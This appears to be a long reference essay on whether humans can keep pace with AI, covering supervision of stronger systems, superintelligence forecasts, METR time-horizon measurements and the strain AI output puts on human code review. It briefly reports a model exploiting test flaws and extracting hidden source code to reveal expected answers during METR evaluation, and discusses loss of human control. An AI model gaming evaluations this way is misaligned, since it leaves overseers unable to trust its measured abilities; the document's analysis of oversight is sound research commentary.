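# Whether humans can keep pace with AI in intellectual work, and what that would require

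## Three meanings of keeping pace, and the claim about the mid-2030s

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, translate documents and prove theorems, and a number of researchers and company heads expect them to overtake human experts in most fields by about 2035. Computer scientists have asked for decades whether people can keep pace with such systems, but the question was mostly philosophical until AI took over a real share of paid intellectual work. The answer depends heavily on what "keeping pace" means, and people who disagree about it often mean different things by the phrase.

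*Matching* means doing an intellectual task as well as the best AI system does it. *Checking* means reliably telling whether an AI system's work is right, which doesn't require being able to produce it. *Directing* means setting the goals of AI systems and keeping the power to correct, stop or replace them. This division is this reference's own, and writers on the subject often use one phrase for all three.

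Hospitals have long relied on people to check and direct the work of surgeons they can't match. A patient who needs a new heart valve can't perform the operation, but she decides whether to have it, can ask another surgeon for a second opinion, and will know within a few months whether she can climb stairs again. Most members of the hospital's board can't perform it either, but they can compare the surgeon's death and complication rates with those of other hospitals, pay an outside team to review the case notes, and suspend the surgeon if the notes look bad.

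The arrangement depends on some conditions that are easy to overlook, though. The board relies on an outside team of surgeons who are about as skilled as the one under review. Results arrive fairly soon and are hard to fake. The surgeon also needs the hospital's operating theatre and salary, so a suspension has force. Without the outside team and the statistics, the board would still have the formal power to suspend someone, but no good way of knowing when to use it. Conversely, a patient's brother who is a surgeon may see exactly what went wrong but have no power to act. It isn't obvious that any of these conditions would hold for AI. In particular, the only reviewers as able as the AI system under review may be other AI systems.

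### Intelligence amplification and Licklider's interim

The hope that people could become more capable along with their machines is about as old as AI. W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, argued in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that solving a problem is largely a matter of selecting the right element from a set of possibilities. Since machines can amplify the power to select, he thought they could also amplify intellectual power, much as engines had amplified muscle. Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute turned this idea into a research programme in a 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, and by the mid-1960s his team was using the system it had built daily.

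The programme, called *intelligence amplification*, aimed to use information technology to improve human reasoning, learning and decision-making, while AI research tried to build a machine that reasons by itself. Supporters presented the programme as a rival to AI that had an easier task, since human intelligence already works and the technology only has to support it. *Augmentation* is broader and covers anything that increases what a person can do, whether through tools or changes to the brain.

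The American psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider belongs to this tradition, but he was less sure than its later admirers that the partnership would last. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) modeled the partnership on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. He distinguished it from the use of machines merely to extend the human arm or eye. He also distinguished it from an arrangement he saw emerging around large computer systems, in which human operators remained only because engineers had aimed at full automation and fallen short.

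His evidence was thin, as he admitted. In 1957 he kept a record of his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs. In one case he spent several hours converting other people's measurements into comparable form, then saw the answer within seconds. He therefore proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results, while computers do the routine work in between. This is close to an arrangement in which people still direct and check the work but hand over much of the rest.

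Sixty-six years later, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, applied a version of the same split to software engineering. His keynote at a large machine-learning conference, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), divides software work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering it, which includes understanding the code well enough to answer for it. By his account, AI is compressing only execution, which was perhaps a third of the work to begin with.

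Licklider, however, expected his division of labour to be temporary. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", he wrote, and he conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". An Air Force study group had guessed that machines alone would not do much thinking of military value before 1980. Licklider took this to leave five years for building the partnership and fifteen for using it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", a range so wide that it is hardly a forecast. So one of the founders of the amplification programme already assumed that matching would eventually end. He focused on how to build the partnership and left to others the question of who would check and direct the machines after it ended.

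### The claim, premise by premise

The usual word for what comes after Licklider's interim is superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term, defined it as an intellect that thinks far better than humans do in nearly every field that matters to them. CBS News, in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, traces the idea back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building such systems, uses nearly the same definition, AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Bostrom's definition compares the machine with humans in general, while Good's compares it with the cleverest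 individual. The physicist Max Tegmark of MIT gave CBS News a more extreme example, a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people combined.

No single text seems to have introduced the mid-2030s as the date. Several people have separately given dates near it, though not always for the same event. In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leading OpenAI, wrote in the company's *Governance of superintelligence* that it was "conceivable" for AI to exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years, or by 2033. AI Futures, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a model at the end of December 2025 that put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. By September 2026, CBS News gave the group's range as one to ten years. Elon Musk expects AI to be in charge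 of the world by 2036, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade*.

Others put the date much earlier or don't give one. Tao Lin, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, told an interviewer that he personally expects AI to match the best human experts in almost every field by roughly the end of 2027 (*'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*, The Free Press Journal). Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky give no year in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that it might take ten more years, or the breakthrough might come tomorrow.

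"Conceivable" is a much weaker word than "expects", and exceeding experts in most domains is a much weaker achievement than running the world. What these statements share can be written as an argument with three premises:

1. By about 2035, AI systems pass expert performance in most intellectual tasks.
2. Unaided human ability barely changes in that time.
3. No augmentation closes the difference.

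If all three hold, then by the mid-2030s no person, with or without help, matches AI at most intellectual work. Some people who make the claim drop the word "most" and conclude that no human mind will match AI at anything intellectual, which would require Good's machine, not merely the one OpenAI's leaders described. AI can also outperform a field's typical expert for a long time while a few people still outperform the AI.

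Forecasters disagree about whether AI will reach that point by 2035. Specialists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 23 per cent chance to its scenario of rapid progress, in which AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and finishes years of research in days or weeks, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

The premise about unaided ability looks the safest. Nine years is very little time for biology, or even schooling, to change it. A child born in late 2026 will be eight or nine in 2035, so nothing that works through future children can help by then. If the premise is wrong, it may be because unaided ability declines. *Being Human in 2035* (Anderson and Rainie, 2025), a canvass of expert opinion for Elon University, found many experts concerned about how a decade of adopting AI will affect people's complex thinking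 and ability to act independently, though it did not measure those effects. A decline in unaided skill would widen the difference between humans and AI even if AI stopped improving, and it would make people worse at checking AI's work as well as matching it.

Most of the serious disagreement is about augmentation. Soares and Yudkowsky call the whole project of getting humans to keep up with AIs "doomed" in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, another page of the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They still favour enhancing people, but for other reasons. Narayanan thinks people equipped with AI can stay ahead of AI acting alone, because what people have learned and the tools they have limit their performance far more than biology does.

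The premise is worth arguing about only if "augmented" means that the person adds something, so that the person and the AI together do at least as well as the AI alone, partly because of the person. Without that requirement, anyone with access to the best AI system could match it by passing on its answer unchanged. A person who adds nothing has delegated the task, and what matters then is whether they can check the result and take the task back.

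### From "cannot match" to "cannot supervise"

Nothing so far implies that people lose control. That conclusion also requires the assumption, which writers often leave unstated, that people can't supervise a system they can't match. Musk is unusually open about this assumption. NDTV reported that he told a podcast it would be hard to imagine humans in charge if AI were vastly more intelligent than them, and that he compared humans' position with that of chimpanzees.

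The step is false as a general rule, since the hospital board and nearly every other employer of specialists are counterexamples. But it does hold for chimpanzees, which can't check human work or correct or replace the humans who decide what happens to their forests. Humans have an advantage that chimpanzees lacked, because people build AI systems, choose how to train them and decide whether to run them, whereas chimpanzees did not build people. However, the difference in ability that Musk has in mind is enormous, while the difference between a board member and a surgeon is small (twenty years earlier the board member might have gone to medical school). The hospital example shows that supervision survives a small difference in ability, but it provides very little evidence about a large one.

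Other people reach Musk's conclusion for different reasons, which cast doubt on different kinds of keeping pace. According to Popular Science, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody will ever be able to reliably predict what a human-level general AI can do, and that nobody can reliably control it without such predictions. This bears mainly on directing. A person can check finished work without having predicted that the system could do it, but keeping the power to stop a system means guarding against things it might do, which is hard without a good idea of what those are. Kokotajlo's worry is closer to checking. He wrote in September 2026 that future AIs will be "much smarter and harder to understand" than the present ones, which he thinks their makers already fail to control.

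He also argued that even if the companies succeed in controlling superintelligent systems, those systems would obey very few people. Humans would then be directing AI, but nearly everyone alive would have no part in it.

Some researchers take seriously the possibility that people who cannot match an AI system also cannot supervise it. They call the difference in ability between an AI system and its supervisor the *capability gap*. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let a weaker supervisor, human or AI, judge a stronger system reliably. OpenAI's leaders acknowledged in 2023 that making a superintelligence safe was "an open research question", and scalable oversight is one line of work on it. Better tools or a better brain would narrow the gap by making humans more capable, and slower AI development would at least keep it from widening so fast. Scalable oversight instead tries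 to make supervision work despite the gap.

The gap also varies by task. A supervisor can be far behind AI at proving theorems but only slightly behind at noticing that a budget doesn't add up. Supervision will probably fail in some kinds of work years before others, and the order may not match how difficult the work is for people.

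## How fast AI performance is rising relative to human experts

Ordinary test scores are a poor guide to how the gap between AI and human experts changes over several years. A score of 80 per cent doesn't show how far a system is from a human expert, and once most systems score close to 100, the test no longer separates them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Much of the debate about the mid-2030s is now about whether that doubling will continue and what it would mean if it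 did.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable times. An AI *agent*, meaning a language model plus software that lets it run programs and use tools, then attempts each task six times. Agents tend to fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success at any length:

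chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the formula predicts 50 per cent success. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve predicts 80 per cent success.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being even on each. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

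The people whose work METR times don't know the code base and haven't sat in on earlier meetings, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. An engineer who already knows the project might need far less time. The "human expert" in these comparisons is therefore a skilled person who is new to the project, which is a lower standard than the best specialist in a field.

### From four minutes to sixteen hours

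In January 2026, METR enlarged its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models on the new version, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). The first five rows below come from that update. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is a later METR estimate, reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon | Confidence interval |
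|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
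| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable |

METR corrected a mistake in its method in March 2026. The correction lowered recent values by up to a fifth, so the entries for late 2025 are probably a little high.

The last two rows show the suite running out of hard tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left very little evidence for an upper limit on its ability. Lee quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The human data is also limited, since METR had timed people on only five of the January suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

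Most AI tests eventually reach *saturation*, when the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to measure further progress. Researchers usually respond by writing a harder test. SemiAnalysis did so in November 2026 with *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which covers chip design, biology, law, finance and other fields where its analysts expect AI to earn the most. The best model scored 12 per cent. This is weak evidence of a ceiling on AI performance, because people writing a hard test choose tasks that current models fail.

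METR has also been writing longer tasks. It published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding.

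The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. LessWrong author ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon without changing how fast they grow. An error that grows with task length would affect the doubling time, for example if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this with the available data.

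Estimates of how fast AI is improving depend on the choice of tasks. With its newer task suite, METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The older suite gave 109 days since 2024, so swapping some of the tasks made recent progress look about a fifth faster.

Successive doublings may also not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, finds a kink in the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart can therefore hide changes in how fast the underlying ability is growing.

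### Extending the line to a working year

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, which is 167 times the 12-hour horizon, or 7.4 doublings. Starting from February 2026, the horizon would reach a working year in mid-2028 if it doubles every four months, close to the recent pace, or in mid-2030 if it doubles every seven months, the average since 2019.

Uncertainty about the starting point shifts the four-month line's dates by only a little over a year. That line reaches a working year in autumn 2027 if Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was 66 hours, and at the end of 2028 if it was 5 hours. Even from the low starting point, the slow line gets there in early 2031. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, similarly extends METR's trend to a workday, a week, a month and a year. It presents the dates as what follows if the trend continues, not as a forecast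 of when AI will replace software products.

If the length of task that AI can complete had doubled every four months from 12 hours in February 2026, it would be about 57 hours by November. Doubling every seven months would give about 29 hours. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has estimated from a broader index of test scores that the best available models can do tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. If his figure refers to 50 per cent success, progress since February has been closer to the slower rate. But his figure is converted from other tests, and both it and the 12-hour starting point are too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

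A year-long task also differs from a collection of short ones. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. A real year-long task is more like debugging a large system in which each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Nobody has tested AI agents on a representative set of such tasks, and timing people on them would take years.

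The trend could speed up or slow down. It would speed up if AI systems did more of the work of improving AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the conclusions of four METR researchers who spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic investigating this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the company's scores on its own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If time horizons sped up as much as the index, Anthropic's doubling time would roughly halve, though the recent four-month pace may already include part of the effect.

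This evidence is hard for outsiders to evaluate because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The technology writer Ramez Naam, who criticizes forecasts built on METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that much of the speed-up came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

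AI progress would slow if its recent pace depends on something companies can't keep increasing. They have lately put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The share of their computing power used this way can't exceed 100 per cent, so any speed-up that came from raising that share would fade as the share levelled off.

### Success half the time is not reliability

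When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the chart's 50 per cent success threshold. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he calls it "a low bar" and points out that the chart includes no results at 95 or 99 per cent.

Raising the required success rate from 50 per cent to even 80 per cent greatly shortens a model's time horizon. On METR's older suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Claude Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon is about four hours.

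The estimated 99 per cent horizon depends almost entirely on the curve one assumes. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simple model in which an agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute of human-equivalent work. Its chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50 per cent horizon is the half-life. The 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the half-life and the 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth, which for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 93 minutes and 4 minutes. Claude's measured 80 per cent horizon is only 27 minutes, so Ord's simple model is too optimistic in this case. METR's curve, drawn through the measured 50 and 80 per cent horizons and extended to 99 per cent, gives about seven seconds.

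Neither figure deserves much trust, and the almost fortyfold gap between them shows how little anyone knows about high reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result. It expects high-reliability horizons to grow about as fast as the 50 and 80 per cent horizons, since those two trends have been nearly parallel. If that's right, requiring higher reliability only delays the extrapolated dates. Starting from four hours in spring 2026, the 80 per cent horizon would reach a working year in 2029 if it doubles every four months, and in 2031 if it doubles every seven.

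Narayanan's group at Princeton found that reliability rose far less than accuracy across successive AI models. *Accuracy* is the share of tasks an agent gets right on average. *Reliability* covers whether it gets the same task right again, copes with a harmless rewording, recognises when it is probably wrong and limits the damage when it fails. If an agent always fails on the same third of its tasks, people can learn which third and do those tasks themselves, but if its failures are unpredictable, someone has to check all of its work.

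### Work that no program can score

METR scores its tasks automatically, so each task must have a result that a program can check. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that, because of this and other simplifications, we can learn almost nothing about real jobs from METR's chart. He notes that METR itself has listed the differences: the agents don't have to coordinate or compete with anyone, they rarely have to manage a limited resource, and their mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He overstates the case, since software companies do pay for work that resembles METR's tasks. But METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

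Models can also cheat on automatically scored tests. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had run on the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

Research is a harder test because open questions have no answer key. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested frontier agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and the papers' original authors judged the results. The agents did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the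 authors rejected both answers. The main agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result.

Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have spent months on a question may judge an answer harshly if it takes a different approach. Still, they know better than any anonymous reviewer whether an answer makes progress. Other tests from 2026 show a similar gap between models' engineering and their judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so judgment is improving too.

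In another experiment, METR compared agents with volunteers who compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The volunteers needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the six agents tested were cheaper than people only up to budgets of between $0 and $3,300. Beyond that, human work gave more improvement per dollar. The human costs are rough estimates, but in earlier tests METR had also seen agents do well on a small budget and then fall behind.

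The largest body of evidence from real work comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often AI agents complete tasks for the company's researchers. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 per cent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running models at scale.

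Naam estimates the length of task that agents can complete with 80 per cent reliability. He gets about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and nine minutes from similar Google data. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the difference comes from whose work is timed, since a specialist may do a task up to ten times faster than the people METR hires. Even after a tenfold correction, the METR-based estimates would be three or four times as long as Naam's.

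Naam also argues that the 80 per cent horizon in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. But OpenAI's figures for longer tasks show faster progress. Agents succeeded at 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23 per cent of tasks half as long in March. At success rates this low, the horizon more than doubled in seven months. Agents seem to be improving quickly at long tasks, which they still usually fail, but slowly at completing short tasks reliably. The mix of tasks may also have changed as researchers learned which ones to give agents.

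For the mid-2030s, the doubling rate matters more than Naam's starting point of 16 minutes. A working year is about 7,500 times as long, which is 12.9 doublings. Starting in October 2026, the trend would reach a working year in early 2031 if each doubling takes four months, and in spring 2034 if each takes seven. It would get there after 2035 only if real-world doublings take longer than about eight and a half months. The sceptical case therefore depends on slow growth on real tasks persisting for years, and the evidence for it so far covers a few months at one company.

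### Dated forecasts and what they forecast

The table shows the latest central estimates from four groups that people often cite side by side, with the event that each one forecasts.

| Forecaster | Event | Central date | Condition or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI fully automates AI research and development | 2027 | none stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | a fixed set of tests |
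| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | a harder set of tests |
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 | science continues without major disruption |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | AI reaches this level before 2100 |

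AI Futures gives the earliest date. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the group's leader, Kokotajlo, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, a period in which AI improves AI at a rapidly increasing pace. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is less confident. His *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 a little below 50 per cent. If AI Futures is right, the mid-2030s claim will almost certainly come true years early.

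Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast the answers to precisely worded questions. Its date of 2032 is for a system that can pass a long Turing test, do well on exam questions and programming problems, and assemble a model car from instructions. This is limited evidence about when AI will outperform human experts, because a system could meet all these criteria and still lose to experts in most fields, or beat experts at most intellectual work and fail to assemble the car.

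The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is closest to the claim but stricter, because it requires AI to beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while the claim requires only most of them. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that such a system arrives before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, so the unconditional median is later. The institute's superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median date of 2047 on the same condition.

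AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. Its question also covers physical work, so AI could match every lawyer and mathematician years before it met the survey's definition. The median of 2042 is therefore compatible with the mid-2030s claim but doesn't support it. It also puts half of the probability before 2042.

These groups' earlier forecasts have been wrong in different directions. In the original *AI 2027* scenario, which Kokotajlo's group published in 2025, AI was completing software tasks by late 2026 that would take people months. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours is about one working week, so the scenario overestimated progress even on the kind of test most favourable to AI. At the end of 2025 the group moved its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034, and it has now moved it forward to 2027 again. Kwa and colleagues were more cautious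 in 2025, projecting that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years. On the trend lines above, the 50 per cent horizon reaches a working month in 2027 or 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute has acknowledged that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. AI Impacts' respondents moved their date from about 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later, and then to the current 2042. Metaculus forecasters also put general AI decades away at the start of this decade. If forecasters were using the available evidence well, new information should move their dates later about as often as earlier. The repeated moves to earlier dates suggest that they reacted too slowly, which is a reason to treat 2042 and 2050 as somewhat late. The pattern is much weaker support for 2027, which AI Futures abandoned and readopted within about a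 year.

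## Why human review becomes the slowest step

Whichever forecast is right, human review may fail earlier, because it also depends on how much work there is to review. Suppose an AI system is as good at programming as the engineer who reviews it, so she can judge any single piece of its work. If it finishes forty pieces in the time she needs to read one, she must either hold up the other thirty-nine or let them through unread. Making the system less intelligent wouldn't help her, because the problem is its speed.

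### How fast people read and act

Adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute, according to psychologist Marc Brysbaert's 2019 meta-analysis of 190 studies. Looking for mistakes takes longer than ordinary reading. SmartBear, which sells code-review software, advises reviewers to stay below 500 lines of code an hour.

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated such limits in bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes their survey of typing, movement, perception and memory, which found that people process the information that affects a task's outcome at about 10 bits a second in all of them. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A typist working at 120 words a minute hits about ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about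 one bit, which gives about 10 bits a second. By the same calculation, reading at Brysbaert's pace comes to about 20 bits a second.

The estimate counts only what affects the result. Pressing a key harder or blinking between keystrokes doesn't change the text, so it isn't counted. The estimate also excludes the vastly larger amount of information the eyes take in, and it doesn't directly limit how fast a person can review. At 10 bits a second, giving a one-bit verdict of "accept" or "reject" would take a tenth of a second, but reaching that verdict can take an afternoon. The estimate does suggest that better screens and keyboards won't help reviewers much. Zheng and Meister say, half-jokingly, that typing through an advanced brain implant might be about as fast as making a phone call.

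### A ceiling on the overall speed-up

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that they can share. The same reasoning applies when people must do part of a job and AI does the rest. Let *h* be the human share, measured by how long the work used to take, and let AI do everything else *s* times faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

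If people must do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest 100 times faster, a job that used to take a day now takes 0.109 days. That is about 9 times faster, and even an infinitely fast AI would only make it 10 times faster. Halving the human share to a twentieth would increase the speedup to about 17 times. Once AI is fast, reducing the human share speeds up the job far more than making AI faster.

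AI can start the next job while a person reviews the last one. That only raises the gain from ninefold to tenfold, because a person who spends a tenth of a day reviewing each job can finish only ten a day. Hiring more reviewers raises that limit, but each review may take longer if AI produces longer work than people did.

Software is the best place to look for such a ceiling, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group was less likely to be using AI already. The table shows how much activity rose with the full set of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work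 alone. A *commit* is a saved set of related changes, a *pull request* is a proposal to add changes to a shared project, usually after someone else has reviewed them, and a *release* is a version for users.

| Measure | Activity relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
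| Releases | 1.3 times |

Even if AI did its part instantly, a 1.3-fold gain in releases would mean people still do about 77 per cent of the work. Narayanan's estimate that execution was perhaps a third of software work implies a maximum gain of 1.5-fold, which is fairly close. But the comparison is loose, because a release may contain more than it used to, many of the extra lines may be padding, and people do several things besides review between writing code and releasing it.

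Demirer and colleagues also estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and the human work that follows it. At zero, extra code would be useless without proportionally more human work, while at a very high value it could replace that work. Any value below one means speeding up a single stage brings only a limited gain, however fast it becomes.

Demand may also be a limit. New apps became more common on most of the four app marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in the three months after their release didn't rise on any of them. Some of the additional software may not have been worth anyone's time to review. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

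### What one company's reviewers did

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. AI probably doesn't explain the whole increase. When the researchers compared developers before and after they adopted AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they estimated a 1.46-fold increase.

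Across the company, the number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests tripled. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were 310 afterwards. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. Reviews with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, and nearly all the additional load went into approvals without comment. Reviewers' capacity for careful review seems to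 have stayed roughly fixed as the work increased.

It isn't clear that this did any harm. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. The company may have used AI mainly for safer changes. Much of the earlier review may also have been unnecessary.

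Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, have lower review rates. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects. About 61 per cent had no recorded review, and agents alone reviewed most of the others, so 16 per cent had a recorded human review. The people who run these projects may have looked at more of the pull requests without leaving a comment.

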